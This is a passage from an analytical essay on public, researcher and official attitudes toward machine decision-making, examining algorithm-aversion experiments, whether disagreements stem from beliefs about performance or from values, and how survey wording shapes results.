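The nine-country survey, completed weeks before Anthropic's refusal, offers some indirect evidence on public opinion. Autonomous lethal force, which Anthropic ruled out, was the least popular of the six uses in all nine countries, including the United States. But the questions were only about the uses themselves. An American who opposes autonomous weapons might want Congress to forbid them but object to a company doing so through its contracts.

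## Whether the disagreement is about performance or principle

Dario Amodei's stated objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models aren't reliable enough, so better technology might change his mind. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill would object to the same weapons even if they never hit the wrong target.

People can disagree about how much machines should decide on loans or parole because they hold different beliefs or different values. Differences in belief are about how well a machine performs or what its use will cause, so good evidence should shrink them. Differences in values would remain even if both sides agreed about the machine's performance and effects.

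AI researchers seem to think the disagreement is about performance. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) reports that they tend to have a "deficit model" of the public, which usually means assuming that people oppose a technology because they know too little about it. Experiments suggest this assumption is partly right. Telling people that a machine is accurate changes many minds, but it leaves a sizeable group unmoved, especially when the decision is about a person.

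### A model of the disagreement

Suppose a person accepts handing a decision to a machine when

L(h − a) > c

Here L is the harm done by an error, h is the error rate she expects from a human, a is the error rate she expects from the machine, and c is the weight she gives to keeping a human decider. The left-hand side is the average harm she expects the machine to prevent per decision.

Suppose a wrong decision on a bank loan does 100 units of harm. A researcher and a member of the public both think loan officers get 10% of decisions wrong, but the researcher thinks the machine would get 6% wrong and the member of the public thinks 12%. The table shows what happens, for two values of c, if the member of the public comes to share the researcher's belief about the machine.

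| Person | a | L(h − a) | c | Accepts the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.06 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Member of the public, low c | 0.12 | −2 | 2 | No |
| The same person with the researcher's belief | 0.06 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Member of the public, high c | 0.12 | −2 | 6 | No |
| The same person with the researcher's belief | 0.06 | 4 | 6 | No |

If a member of the public comes to share the researcher's belief, the disagreement ends when c is 2 for everyone, but not when c is 6 for the public alone. An ordinary poll can't distinguish these cases, because the member of the public starts by saying no in both.

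Even the person with the high c would accept the machine if she thought its error rate was below 4%. But if her c were above 10, she would refuse even a perfect machine, because eliminating all the officers' errors would save only 10 units. Much of what people call principle may therefore be a high c that some machine could eventually be accurate enough to outweigh.

People can also disagree about how well humans make decisions, so a person's view of AI can improve without her learning anything about AI. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a study of discrimination in public-sector hiring, in which people who had first thought about the limitations of human decision-makers tended to view AI more favorably.

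The main weakness of the model is that c can contain beliefs about consequences. A loan applicant may want an officer to decide because she thinks an officer can correct a mistake if she complains. A bank could address that concern with a good appeals process. In *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2023), a survey of the British public, 59% said clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision would make them more comfortable with AI. An appeals process would do less to satisfy someone who finds it degrading to be judged by a machine at all.

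### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists have studied the belief side of the model most, usually by asking people to choose between a machine's forecasts and a person's. In one of the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used eight facts about each real student, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well the student had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

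Some participants first watched 15 of the model's predictions alongside the true results. A second group made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, a third saw both sets, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

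In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model beat the humans. Yet people who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

In the model's terms, this is mostly a mistaken belief about a. The participants earned money for accuracy and nobody's place at the school depended on their choice, so they had little reason to strongly prefer a human decider, although some may have enjoyed backing their own judgment. The result is a problem for researchers who hope that experience will win people over, because even accurate machines make mistakes, and seeing those mistakes can put people off.

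Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. In the paper's six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included estimating something from a picture and predicting how popular songs would be.

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledged that people may trust an algorithm until they see it perform. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, as they did in most of the 2015 studies. They also found that professionals who make forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. If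 officials behave the same way, some of their attachment to human discretion may come from overrating their own judgment, which would also be a difference in beliefs about performance.

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military. Participants disliked machines making moral decisions, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. They still disliked it when the decision turned out well, which suggests that they objected partly on principle and not only to performance. Limiting the machine to advice was among the more promising ways to make it acceptable, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

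However, one good outcome doesn't tell people that a machine has a low error rate. A participant could read that a machine had saved a patient and still think the outcome was luck. The studies therefore show that good performance in one case isn't enough, which is a weaker result than showing that performance doesn't matter.

### What reviews of the experiments found

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they thought both that it was more capable than humans and that the decision didn't need to take account of anyone's individual circumstances. Otherwise they preferred humans.

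The preference for AI averaged 0.27 standard deviations, and the preference for humans averaged 0.50. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.50 means that about 69% of the ratings of humans were higher than the average rating of AI, which is a clear preference but far from unanimous.

MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for fraud detection but resist it for job interviews, therapy and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, concludes that believing AI to be more capable isn't enough to make people prefer it. Lu says that people want a recruiter or a doctor who can see them as distinct from others.

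This result doesn't prove a difference in values, because the wish for individual treatment is partly about accuracy. An applicant with a gap in her career might think that a machine would misread it and a recruiter wouldn't, however accurate the machine is on average. In the British survey, 61% worried that AI would be less able than employers and recruiters to take account of individual circumstances. An objection is purely about values only if the person would want individual attention even when it made the decision no better.

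The figure of 0.50 also combines decisions for which people think AI is less capable with decisions for which they think it is more capable but want individual treatment. Only the second kind provides much evidence about c.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a smaller average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that resistance to AI changes quickly, depends heavily on context, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Their review covers consumers' responses to AI, so it probably includes many choices that matter less than parole. Neither review supports the idea that a general dislike of machines explains the public's answers about every kind of decision.

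An earlier review by Jussupow and colleagues points more towards values. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) summarises it as finding that people favour human involvement even without evidence that it improves outcomes, and that they prefer systems that only advise. People were most averse to these systems when the alternative was a human expert or someone close to them, which helps explain why a family doctor is harder to replace than an anonymous clerk. But people may assume that human involvement improves outcomes even when they have no evidence that it does, so their preference could still be partly about performance.

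### Telling people that the machine is better

The cleanest way to separate beliefs from values is to fix the error rates and see who still objects. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka did this in an experiment on weapons, and about a third of participants still objected even when the machine was much more accurate. The experiment was about killing, though, so fewer people might object in other settings.

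*In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) reports something similar for more ordinary decisions. Given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm, people divided about equally. After learning something about the algorithms, many switched to them, but many did not. Those who switched behaved like the member of the public whose c is 2, and those who did not switch behaved like the one whose c is 6.

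Some participants whose answers didn't change may not have believed the information they were given. Researchers could check by asking all participants afterwards how often they expect the machine to be wrong. Someone who accepts that the machine makes fewer mistakes than a human and still rejects it values having a human decide, even if that means more mistakes. The experiment can't show what people value if it hasn't convinced them that the machine makes fewer mistakes.

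### Efficiency and control in government

The model separates performance from the drawback of losing a human decision-maker. A British experiment suggests the two may be connected in government, because describing how well AI works can also make people feel they have lost control.

For *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) recruited 1,201 people from an online panel. Each read three short descriptions of how the state might handle tax, welfare benefits and bail. Each description, chosen at random, showed human officials doing the work as they do now, AI doing routine parts of it with clear benefits, or AI with the same benefits and one drawback. The drawback was that the state would come to depend on the AI, that people could not fully challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

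Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense of having lost control, from 1 to 7.

| Description | Average sense of lost control |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | About 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but the state depends on it | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but its reasoning is hidden | 5.43 |

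Reading only about AI's benefits raised participants' trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 but also made them feel less in control. When the description added a drawback, trust fell below its level for human officials, and about two-thirds of participants wanted the state to use less AI. The results were similar for tax, welfare and bail.

Wuttke and colleagues use "failure by success" to describe the risk that governments adopt AI because it works, then lose legitimacy as people notice what they have given up. If they are right, a campaign to correct the public's beliefs about accuracy could make people more aware of both what they gain and what they give up. For example, telling people that AI decides benefit claims faster and more accurately would also inform some of them that AI is making those decisions.

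But the questions probably exaggerate the conflict. One of the two items measuring trust was about whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", which nearly repeats what participants had just read about AI's benefits. The control items were about whether "anonymous forces" make decisions that affect people's lives, and a computer system fits that description fairly well even for someone who doesn't object to it.

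The comparison also favoured the human officials. Participants read about specific faults of AI but not of human decision-making, even though people find it hard to challenge a tax office or see how it reaches decisions. A fairer test would describe AI and human officials with the same drawback. If people objected equally to both, they would be objecting to unaccountable power in general, and a government could address much of their concern by making both kinds of decision easier to challenge.

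### Accuracy against explanation

The British public and AI researchers have answered the same question about the wish for an explanation, which may be one component of c. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute told members of the public that AI can aim to be faster and more accurate than humans but that explaining its decisions may not always be possible, then asked them which of four statements came closest to their own opinion.

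| Statement | UK public |
|---|---|
| The most accurate AI decision matters more than an explanation | 10% |
| Sometimes AI should give an explanation, even if that makes the decision less accurate | 26% |
| AI should always give an explanation, even if that makes all its decisions less accurate | 22% |
| Humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them | 31% |

O'Donovan and colleagues put the same four statements to AI researchers in 2024 and found that they were, on average, less concerned about explanation than the public. This is some of the best evidence that the two groups differ in values, because respondents had to weigh one good against another rather than judge how well AI performs.

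It isn't proof, though, because researchers know that AI systems' explanations can be misleading and may value them less for that reason. Researchers also have a more technical idea of what explaining a decision involves, a caution O'Donovan and colleagues give about their comparisons with the public in general. A loan applicant may only want to know which debt counted against her, while a researcher may be thinking of what happens inside the model.

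Together, 58% chose one of the first three statements, which all leave the decision to AI, so the results also don't show that most of the public wants humans to decide. The statement about human decision-makers was the most popular single answer, and the top choice among people aged 45 and over. But it doesn't mention any loss of accuracy, so those who picked it may have thought they were giving up nothing.

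Other research suggests that the public cares about accuracy more than the 10% implies. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. People wanted to understand AI's decisions, particularly when the stakes were high, but prioritized accuracy when they had to choose between the two. The British survey let people avoid this choice by choosing a human, so the studies may disagree less than they seem to. If AI is going to make a decision anyway, people may well want it to be right above all, but many would still rather have a person make it.

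### Workers and AI experts

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) compared how much human involvement workers and AI experts see in office tasks. Between January and May 2025, the Stanford team surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they do on a computer, such as analysing a borrower's finances. Fifty-two AI researchers and practitioners rated the same tasks.

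Both groups used a five-level Human Agency Scale:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| H1 | AI handles the task entirely on its own |
| H2 | AI needs minimal human input to do its best |
| H3 | AI and the human are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | AI needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | AI can't function without continuous human involvement |

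On 47.5% of tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than experts thought necessary. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, and workers chose a lower level on the remaining quarter or so. Agreement was low partly because the ratings are imprecise. Two people picking levels at random would agree a fifth of the time, and the experts agreed only moderately with each other. But random error would not make workers choose a higher level than experts almost twice as often as a lower one.

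Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is a question about performance. A worker who would love to hand over her invoices but thinks AI would get them wrong should answer that a lot of collaboration is needed. The 47.5% may therefore reflect what workers believe about AI's performance as much as what they prefer. Shao and colleagues describe the result as a difference between what workers want and what the technology requires, but the wording of the question doesn't quite support that description.

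Workers also rated how much they would want AI to do a task if it could do the whole task, which comes closer to measuring their values. The average answer was above the middle of the scale for 46.1% of tasks, so workers were not keen to hand over about half of their tasks even if AI could do them. They were less willing when they enjoyed a task or worried about losing their job, although both links were weak.

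Enjoyment and job security are good reasons for workers to want a human involved, but a bank customer has no stake in whether the credit analyst enjoys her work. The customer may also want a human to decide, but for a different reason, such as having somebody to appeal to.

Doubts about performance were more common when workers spoke in their own words. Of the 28% who expressed a fear or a negative view about using AI in their daily work, 45% said they didn't trust its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared losing their job and 16% said it lacked human qualities. Better systems might reassure the workers who doubt AI's reliability but alarm those who fear for their jobs.

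### Driverless cars

Driving should be an easy case for the belief explanation. Passengers mostly want to arrive unhurt, nobody is judging them, and driverless cars have a long performance record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

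Yet in February 2026, only 23% of Americans told Pew they would be at least somewhat comfortable riding in a driverless car. Beliefs about how well AI drives could explain much of this. In Pew's 2024 survey, 19% of the public thought AI drove better than people, and the model predicts that the two shares will be close if c is small. But the surveys questioned different samples, so nobody knows whether the same kinds of people gave both answers.

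An older British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute fits this reading but also found concerns of other kinds. In it, 32% picked fewer accidents as a benefit of driverless cars, while 62% worried that the cars would be unreliable and 59% worried that it would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake. A lower crash rate would make this last problem less frequent but would not solve it.

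A person can also accept Waymo's figures and still reasonably decline a ride. Suppose a human taxi driver has an injury crash on one ride in 100,000. A car with 82% fewer crashes would lower the passenger's risk by less than one in 100,000. If she finds an empty driver's seat even slightly unnerving, that discomfort could outweigh the benefit. But a city that allowed ten million of these rides would prevent about 82 injury crashes. This difference in scale may help explain why many local officials were more willing to support self-driving cars than to ride in one.

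Driverless cars also make mistakes that a careful human driver probably wouldn't. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. If people judge cars as Dietvorst's participants judged the admissions model, a few incidents like this could matter more to them than millions of uneventful miles.

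They may be right to take such incidents seriously. A strange mistake can be a sign of a weakness that has not yet hurt anyone, and a single software fault could affect the whole fleet. A low average crash rate is strong evidence about ordinary driving but weaker evidence about rare emergencies. Two people who both accept the 82% figure could therefore still disagree about how well the cars perform, before reaching any question of principle.

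## How question wording changes the differences

People who agree about a machine can still give different answers if they hear different questions, or if they hear the same question and picture different machines. Some of the gaps between researchers, officials and the public could therefore come from the questionnaires. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording, and pollsters test for one by randomly assigning people different wordings. Two polls with different wordings usually also have different respondents and dates, so a difference between their results doesn't prove that the wording mattered.

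A change in wording may shift people's answers without changing the gap between two groups. Suppose 50% of researchers and 30% of the public would let "AI" approve loans. If calling it "a statistical model" adds ten points in both groups, the gap stays at 20 points, but if it adds ten points only among the public, the gap shrinks to 10. Survey teams can tell these cases apart only by varying the wording in both groups. Hardly any have done this, and most of the experiments tested only the public.

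### "Algorithm", "computer program" or "AI"

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports the best experiment on terms for machines. The team gave 622 people, mostly British, a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a manager or a machine evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. In the other, the manager or machine told him which part of a factory's machinery to check. The machine had one of six names, and nothing else about it varied. Participants rated how much they trusted the manager or machine to do the task well, from 1 to 7.

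| Decision-maker | Trust in evaluating Chris | Trust in assigning his work |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

When the machine evaluated Chris, people trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" 1.2 points more than "artificial intelligence", with a margin of error of about half a point. This more than halved the gap in trust between the machine and the manager. The word "sophisticated" is praise, which may explain some of the difference. But "sophisticated statistical model" was the least trusted name when the machine assigned work, so no term makes people more favourable to every use. The task mattered more than the name, since trust in "artificial intelligence" was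 almost twice as high for assigning work as for evaluating it.

People also trusted the "robot" slightly more than "artificial intelligence" in both tasks, so mentioning robots in the British and Japanese survey about AI in parliament may not have lowered support.

In a separate experiment with 397 people, Langer and colleagues asked whether a machine would do 13 tasks better or worse than a human, including assessing job applicants and predicting who will reoffend. Each participant saw one of ten terms for the machine, and the choice of term made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people who compare a machine with a human may think of every machine simply as "not a human". If so, the choice of term should have little effect on Pew's questions about whether AI does better or worse than people, but more effect on questions about trust. However, with only about 40 people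 per term, the experiment could have missed an effect of a quarter of a point on its five-point scale.

Langer and colleagues also argue that the term used can determine whether one study confirms another. Lee had earlier found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an "algorithm" that assigned work. The new experiment found significantly lower trust in four of the six machines than in a manager, but not in the "computer program" or the "robot". One of the four was the "algorithm", Lee's own term, so something other than the name must explain at least that difference from Lee's result. The experiments predate ChatGPT, and "AI" may now bring a chatbot to mind.

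### Assisting, deciding and the human alternative

The clearest comparison of "assist" and "decide" comes from the war-college officers, who trusted a machine 0.09 points less, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it was fully autonomous than when a person shared control. Biester (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military*, also found that young adults who read about an AI system that gave a commander recommendations trusted it significantly more than those who read about one that engaged targets itself.

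An adviser and a decider do different things, so these are not framing effects in the strict sense. Somebody who accepts a machine as an adviser but not as a decider has understood the question. Problems arise when questions don't specify the machine's role, or when analysts combine the answers afterwards. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which compares surveys from before and after the boom, offered both "AI decision with human oversight" and "AI-assisted human decision", then merged them as "human-AI collaboration". In the hiring scenario, the share choosing the first rose from about 18% to 20%, while the share choosing the second fell. The merged figure hides this movement and groups people who would give the machine the final say with people who would not, though the paper also reports the separate figures.

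People can rate AI much higher when it works with a person. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), average trust was 3.02 for AI agents working alone, 3.43 for teams of humans and AI, and 3.41 for human workers. Participants rated all three, so this wasn't a test of wording, but the results suggest that answers to a question about "AI" may depend a lot on whether respondents imagine a person working with it.

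Questions also differ in whether they mention a human alternative and whether they say how often the machine and the human make mistakes. In the experiment on drone strikes, few people preferred the autonomous drone when they read nothing about relative risk or read that the risks were equal, but most preferred it when they read that it was slightly safer. So when a question leaves out performance, the public seems to answer roughly as if the machine were no better than a person. Researchers may assume a more accurate machine, at least for driving, where many of them think AI already does better. If so, leaving out the error rates could widen the gap between the groups even if both have the same values.

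In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024), all of the roughly 9,000 respondents saw error rates. They chose between pairs of deciders, human or algorithmic, to decide whether to release defendants before trial or approve bank loans. The descriptions varied in the rate of crime or default that followed and in how often the decider wrongly treated white and minority people as bad risks. Respondents gave most weight to crime or default and least to fairness, defined as the difference between the two groups' error rates.

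Pew found widespread concern about bias among both experts and the public, but its respondents didn't have to give anything up for fairness. Bansak and Paulson's respondents did, which may explain why they gave fairness less weight than Pew's findings would suggest. They also had to work out the unfairness themselves by subtracting one error rate from another, and some may not have done so. An experiment that printed the difference for a random half of respondents would measure how much of the low weight comes from the layout.

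### Oneself or others, human review and "not sure"

A search found no experiment that randomly assigned people to consider either a decision about their own loan or job or the same decision about a stranger's. The closest evidence comes from the American local officials, many of whom were more supportive of self-driving cars than willing to ride in one. The same officials answered both questions, so the difference isn't due to who was asked, but supporting a technology is a different act from riding in it. The public seems more willing to let AI decide their own loans, but that comparison relies on two separate polls.

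*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment on human review, in which 292 people chose between a prediction from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate participant. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Being able to adjust the recommendation, instead of having to accept it, raised the preference for the algorithm by seven percentage points. It also made the final predictions less accurate, because people were less likely to adjust the worst recommendations.

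The seven-point effect is small and comes from a small sample, and making a prediction is very different from deciding on parole. The participants were also correcting a machine they were using themselves, whereas a rejected loan applicant wants someone else to correct the bank's machine. The British experiment on AI in government is closer to the loan applicant's situation. Its participants felt much less in control when the description added that people could not fully challenge the AI's decisions. This shows the effect of removing an appeal, and offering one might not increase people's sense of control by as much.

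Nobody seems to have randomly removed the "not sure" option from a question about machine autonomy, but doing so could change the gap between groups considerably. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 47% of university researchers and 37% of the British public wanted AI companies to train their models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Excluding those answers removes the ten-point gap, leaving both shares at about 49%.

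The same check can show that a gap doesn't depend on how unsure people would have answered. If every unsure expert had said no to Pew's question about trusting AI with important decisions, and every unsure member of the public had said yes, experts would still have led by 15 points, 51% to 36%. Experts also lead by eight points in thinking that AI makes better hiring decisions than people, but the same assumption would put the public 14 points ahead.

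### The same words, different machines

Comparing two groups' answers to the same question can be misleading, because each group may picture a different machine. Suppose a survey asks whether AI should decide who gets a loan. A researcher may picture a model that the bank has tested on thousands of old loans and that weighs income, debts and past payments, while a shop assistant may picture a chatbot reading her application. The researcher says yes and the shop assistant says no, but they might agree about each system if the survey described it.

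Langer and colleagues provide some evidence that people who like technology attach different ideas to the same terms. Whichever term they saw, participants who scored higher on "affinity for technology" thought the system was less complex, more familiar and easier to control, and were less likely to think it had a mind of its own. The differences were modest. Each extra point of affinity, on a six-point scale, went with about 0.24 points more familiarity on a five-point scale. But the average participant scored about 3 on affinity, and many AI researchers would presumably score near 6. If the same trend held, those researchers would rate the system's familiarity about 0.7 points higher than the average participant did.

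Researchers don't all picture the same thing either. O'Donovan and colleagues' sample ranged from highly theoretical researchers to people who study how particular systems are used. What people picture can also change over time, since AI is "a varied and shifting concept", as Dreksler and colleagues put it. A survey team can reduce the problem by describing what the machine does instead of only naming it. It can also ask a few people from each group to think aloud as they answer, which would show whether a shop assistant, for example, has a chatbot in mind.

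### Hearing the arguments first

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefs respondents before asking their opinion, to try to make up for their lack of information. In *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025), 1,202 adults from opt-in panels read about AI's benefits and dangers, then rated arguments for and against several proposals. One proposal would require AI programs to pass tests before anyone could use them for decisions with significant effects, such as loans, hiring and medical coverage. Another, an international treaty, would let weapons use AI to find a target but require a human to decide whether to fire.

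| Proposal | Found each argument for it convincing | Found each argument against it convincing | Favoured it in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for AI that makes significant decisions | 77–84% | 59–69% | 79% |
| Treaty against lethal autonomous weapons | 74–81% | 60–64% | 74% |

The survey can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's opinion. Every respondent saw the arguments before giving an opinion of each proposal, so there are no earlier answers to compare and no group that didn't see them. Teneo's test of arguments on the British public did include a group that read nothing. Respondents to the American survey may have wavered, but it didn't measure this. The University of Maryland's announcement of the results (2025) could suggest that they did, because it describes Americans as receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation but "ultimately" in favour of the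 proposals.

The results show that people can support these rules and still find arguments against them convincing. The most successful argument against testing was that federal officials would build their own biases into the tests, which 69% found convincing. Since 79% favoured testing, at least 48% must have favoured it despite finding this argument convincing. Support also rose with education, from 75% of people with a high school education or less to 93% of people with postgraduate degrees. This counts against the idea that people backed the proposal because they couldn't follow the objections.

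In an earlier round, which Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) describe in *Artificial Intelligence*, 81% of 3,610 registered voters supported each proposal. Experts on both sides of the debate had reviewed the text, but a reviewed text can still favour one side. In the 2025 version, an argument for testing always came first, and the arguments in favour described people who had lost wages, homes or medical treatment because of AI, while those against were mostly about innovation and bureaucracy. The team could have checked whether the order affected answers by reversing it for half the respondents.

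Of the two proposals, only the treaty requires a human to make the final decision. As with audits, people can support testing without wanting a human to decide. The treaty also involves inspections by a United Nations agency, and some of the 26% who opposed it may have disliked the inspections rather than the requirement for a human decision.

### The dispute over surveying researchers

Survey teams disagree about what to ask AI researchers, too. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks them for probabilities of extreme outcomes. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), 2,778 researchers made predictions in October 2023, including the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% for most versions of the question.

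O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, argue that asking experts for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and prevents them from describing risk in other ways. In their own survey, only 3% of researchers named an existential risk as their main worry.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, had already defended its methods in *FAQ* (2025). The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so fear of extinction could not have led most people to join. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few sceptics could have dropped out partway. The survey also asked half the respondents about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before mentioning extinction. Most tellingly, the median estimate was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the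 social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

The survey also included a wording experiment, which is rare in research on AI researchers. Each respondent was randomly given one of three versions of the extinction question. The first asked about extinction or a similar loss of power from any advance in AI, the second only about cases where humans could not control AI, and the third only about the next 100 years. The second version got a median of 10%, higher than the first, although it covers fewer routes to disaster and so can't be more probable. Mentioning loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine. Grace acknowledges that researchers' predictions are often inconsistent when questions are framed differently.

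A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues poses a more serious challenge. One group of respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual way. Grace replies that, to her knowledge, only one study has observed this effect, and that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give probabilities similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher. Her reply is reasonable, but AI Impacts could settle the matter by giving the "1 in X" version to a random part of its next sample.

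The two surveys' headline results are compatible. A homeowner can think there is a 5% chance of a fire and still worry most about her mortgage. The 5% is good evidence that typical researchers don't dismiss the danger, and the 3% that few put it first. Grace also agrees that the forecasts are not very reliable and defends them mainly as better than unspoken guesses. The University College London team's strongest objection is to treating the 5% as a summary of what researchers think about AI.

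They also disagree about whose sample is better. Grace compares a 15% response rate for AI Impacts with 4% for University College London, while O'Donovan and colleagues give their own rate as 7.6%. The two London figures differ because 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited started the survey (7.6%), but only 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%). The 15% for AI Impacts counts everyone who entered any answer, and 14% reached the last question. By either measure, the response rate for AI Impacts was two to three times as high.

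One survey's results can also become part of another's wording. Before asking voters about an international agency for large-scale AI, Kull and colleagues told them that more than half of AI experts saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, "even possibly human extinction". Support for the agency was 77%. It is not known whether support would have differed if the briefing had instead mentioned that few researchers name extinction as their main worry.

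### Rewriting a loaded question

"Should companies be free to let unaccountable AI decide who deserves a job, instead of an experienced manager?" is an invented question with two possible answers, yes and no. The table shows how to make it more neutral.

| Loaded wording | Replacement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Should companies be free to" | "Is it acceptable for the company to" | Asks for approval without also asking about the law |
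| "unaccountable" | "A rejected applicant can ask a manager to look again" | Replaces a verdict with a fact about review |
| "AI" | "a computer program that compares the applications" | Gives everyone a similar machine to picture |
| "decide who deserves a job" | "picks one person and sends the offer before anyone checks the choice" | Specifies the level of autonomy and drops "deserves" |
| "instead of an experienced manager" | "or have a manager choose. People hired in either way have done equally well" | Stops people comparing a good manager with a machine of unknown quality |
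| Yes or no | Acceptable, unacceptable or not sure | Doesn't force an opinion on people who have none |

The new question reads: "A company has 300 applicants for one job. It can use a computer program that compares the applications, picks one person and sends the offer before anyone checks the choice, or have a manager choose. People hired in either way have done equally well. A rejected applicant can ask a manager to look again. Is it acceptable for the company to use the program?"

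This is fairer, but it can still influence answers. People who would object to a less accurate program can't say so, and "computer program" was among the least trusted terms for evaluating Chris and the most trusted for assigning his work. A careful team would therefore vary these details at random and report how much each one mattered. Kern, Gerdon and colleagues did this in *Humans versus machines* (2022), a large experiment on automated decisions, because the context and design of a system are otherwise hard to separate.

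### Differences that survive a change of wording

Experiments that vary the same description in two groups are the best test of whether a difference between them depends on wording. In the Finnish experiment, administrators and citizens both saw decisions as more legitimate when a person had more discretion. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, reading about an adviser's extensive testing influenced West Point cadets far more than the public, so the gap between the two groups depended on how the adviser was described.

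No experiment seems to have tested how question wording changes the gaps between AI researchers and the public. The researchers' greater optimism has the best indirect support, because it appears in questions about AI's effect on the country, the balance of risks and benefits, and the likelihood of economic gains. However, all of these researchers volunteered for surveys about AI, and any bias this caused would remain whatever the wording. The gap in expected trust also looks real, since it would remain however the unsure respondents had answered, but surveys have measured it only with Pew's wording. On hiring, the differences between experts and the public are small and can change direction depending on how an analyst treats "not sure" answers.

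The effect of wording has been tested least on the questions closest to who should have the final say. Nobody has checked whether researchers and the public still differ when both are told the machine's error rate, when a rejected applicant can appeal, or when the decision is about them. The finding that the public wants explanations more than researchers do rests on one set of four statements. Officials and researchers haven't been asked the same question, so we can't tell how wording affects the differences between them.

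Testing whether wording changes the gap between experts and the public would not require a larger survey than those that already exist. If Pew had given a second wording to a random half of its 1,013 experts and a random half of its 5,410 members of the public, the margin of error for a change in the gap would have been about seven points. That is small enough to detect the halving of a 38-point gap, but not of an eight-point gap.

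## Which differences last

A gap between two groups can still close within a few years, even if it appears however the question is worded. Most of the comparisons between researchers, officials and the public come from a single survey, so they can't show whether the groups' views are getting closer or further apart.

### Three kinds of stability

A group's average can stay the same while its members change their minds. Suppose that in spring, 40 out of 100 people oppose letting AI approve loans. If 15 of them support it by summer and 15 others have come to oppose it, opposition is still 40%, although 30 people have switched sides. The gap between two groups can also stay the same while both averages change.

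Only a repeated paired survey, which puts the same questions to two groups more than once, can show whether a gap between them lasts. A search found no repeated survey on machine autonomy that paired the public with AI researchers or officials. Pew's paired survey of 2024 is the obvious one to repeat. With samples of the same size, the margin of error for a change in the gap would be about five points, so Pew could detect a fall in the expected-trust gap from 38 points to 30.

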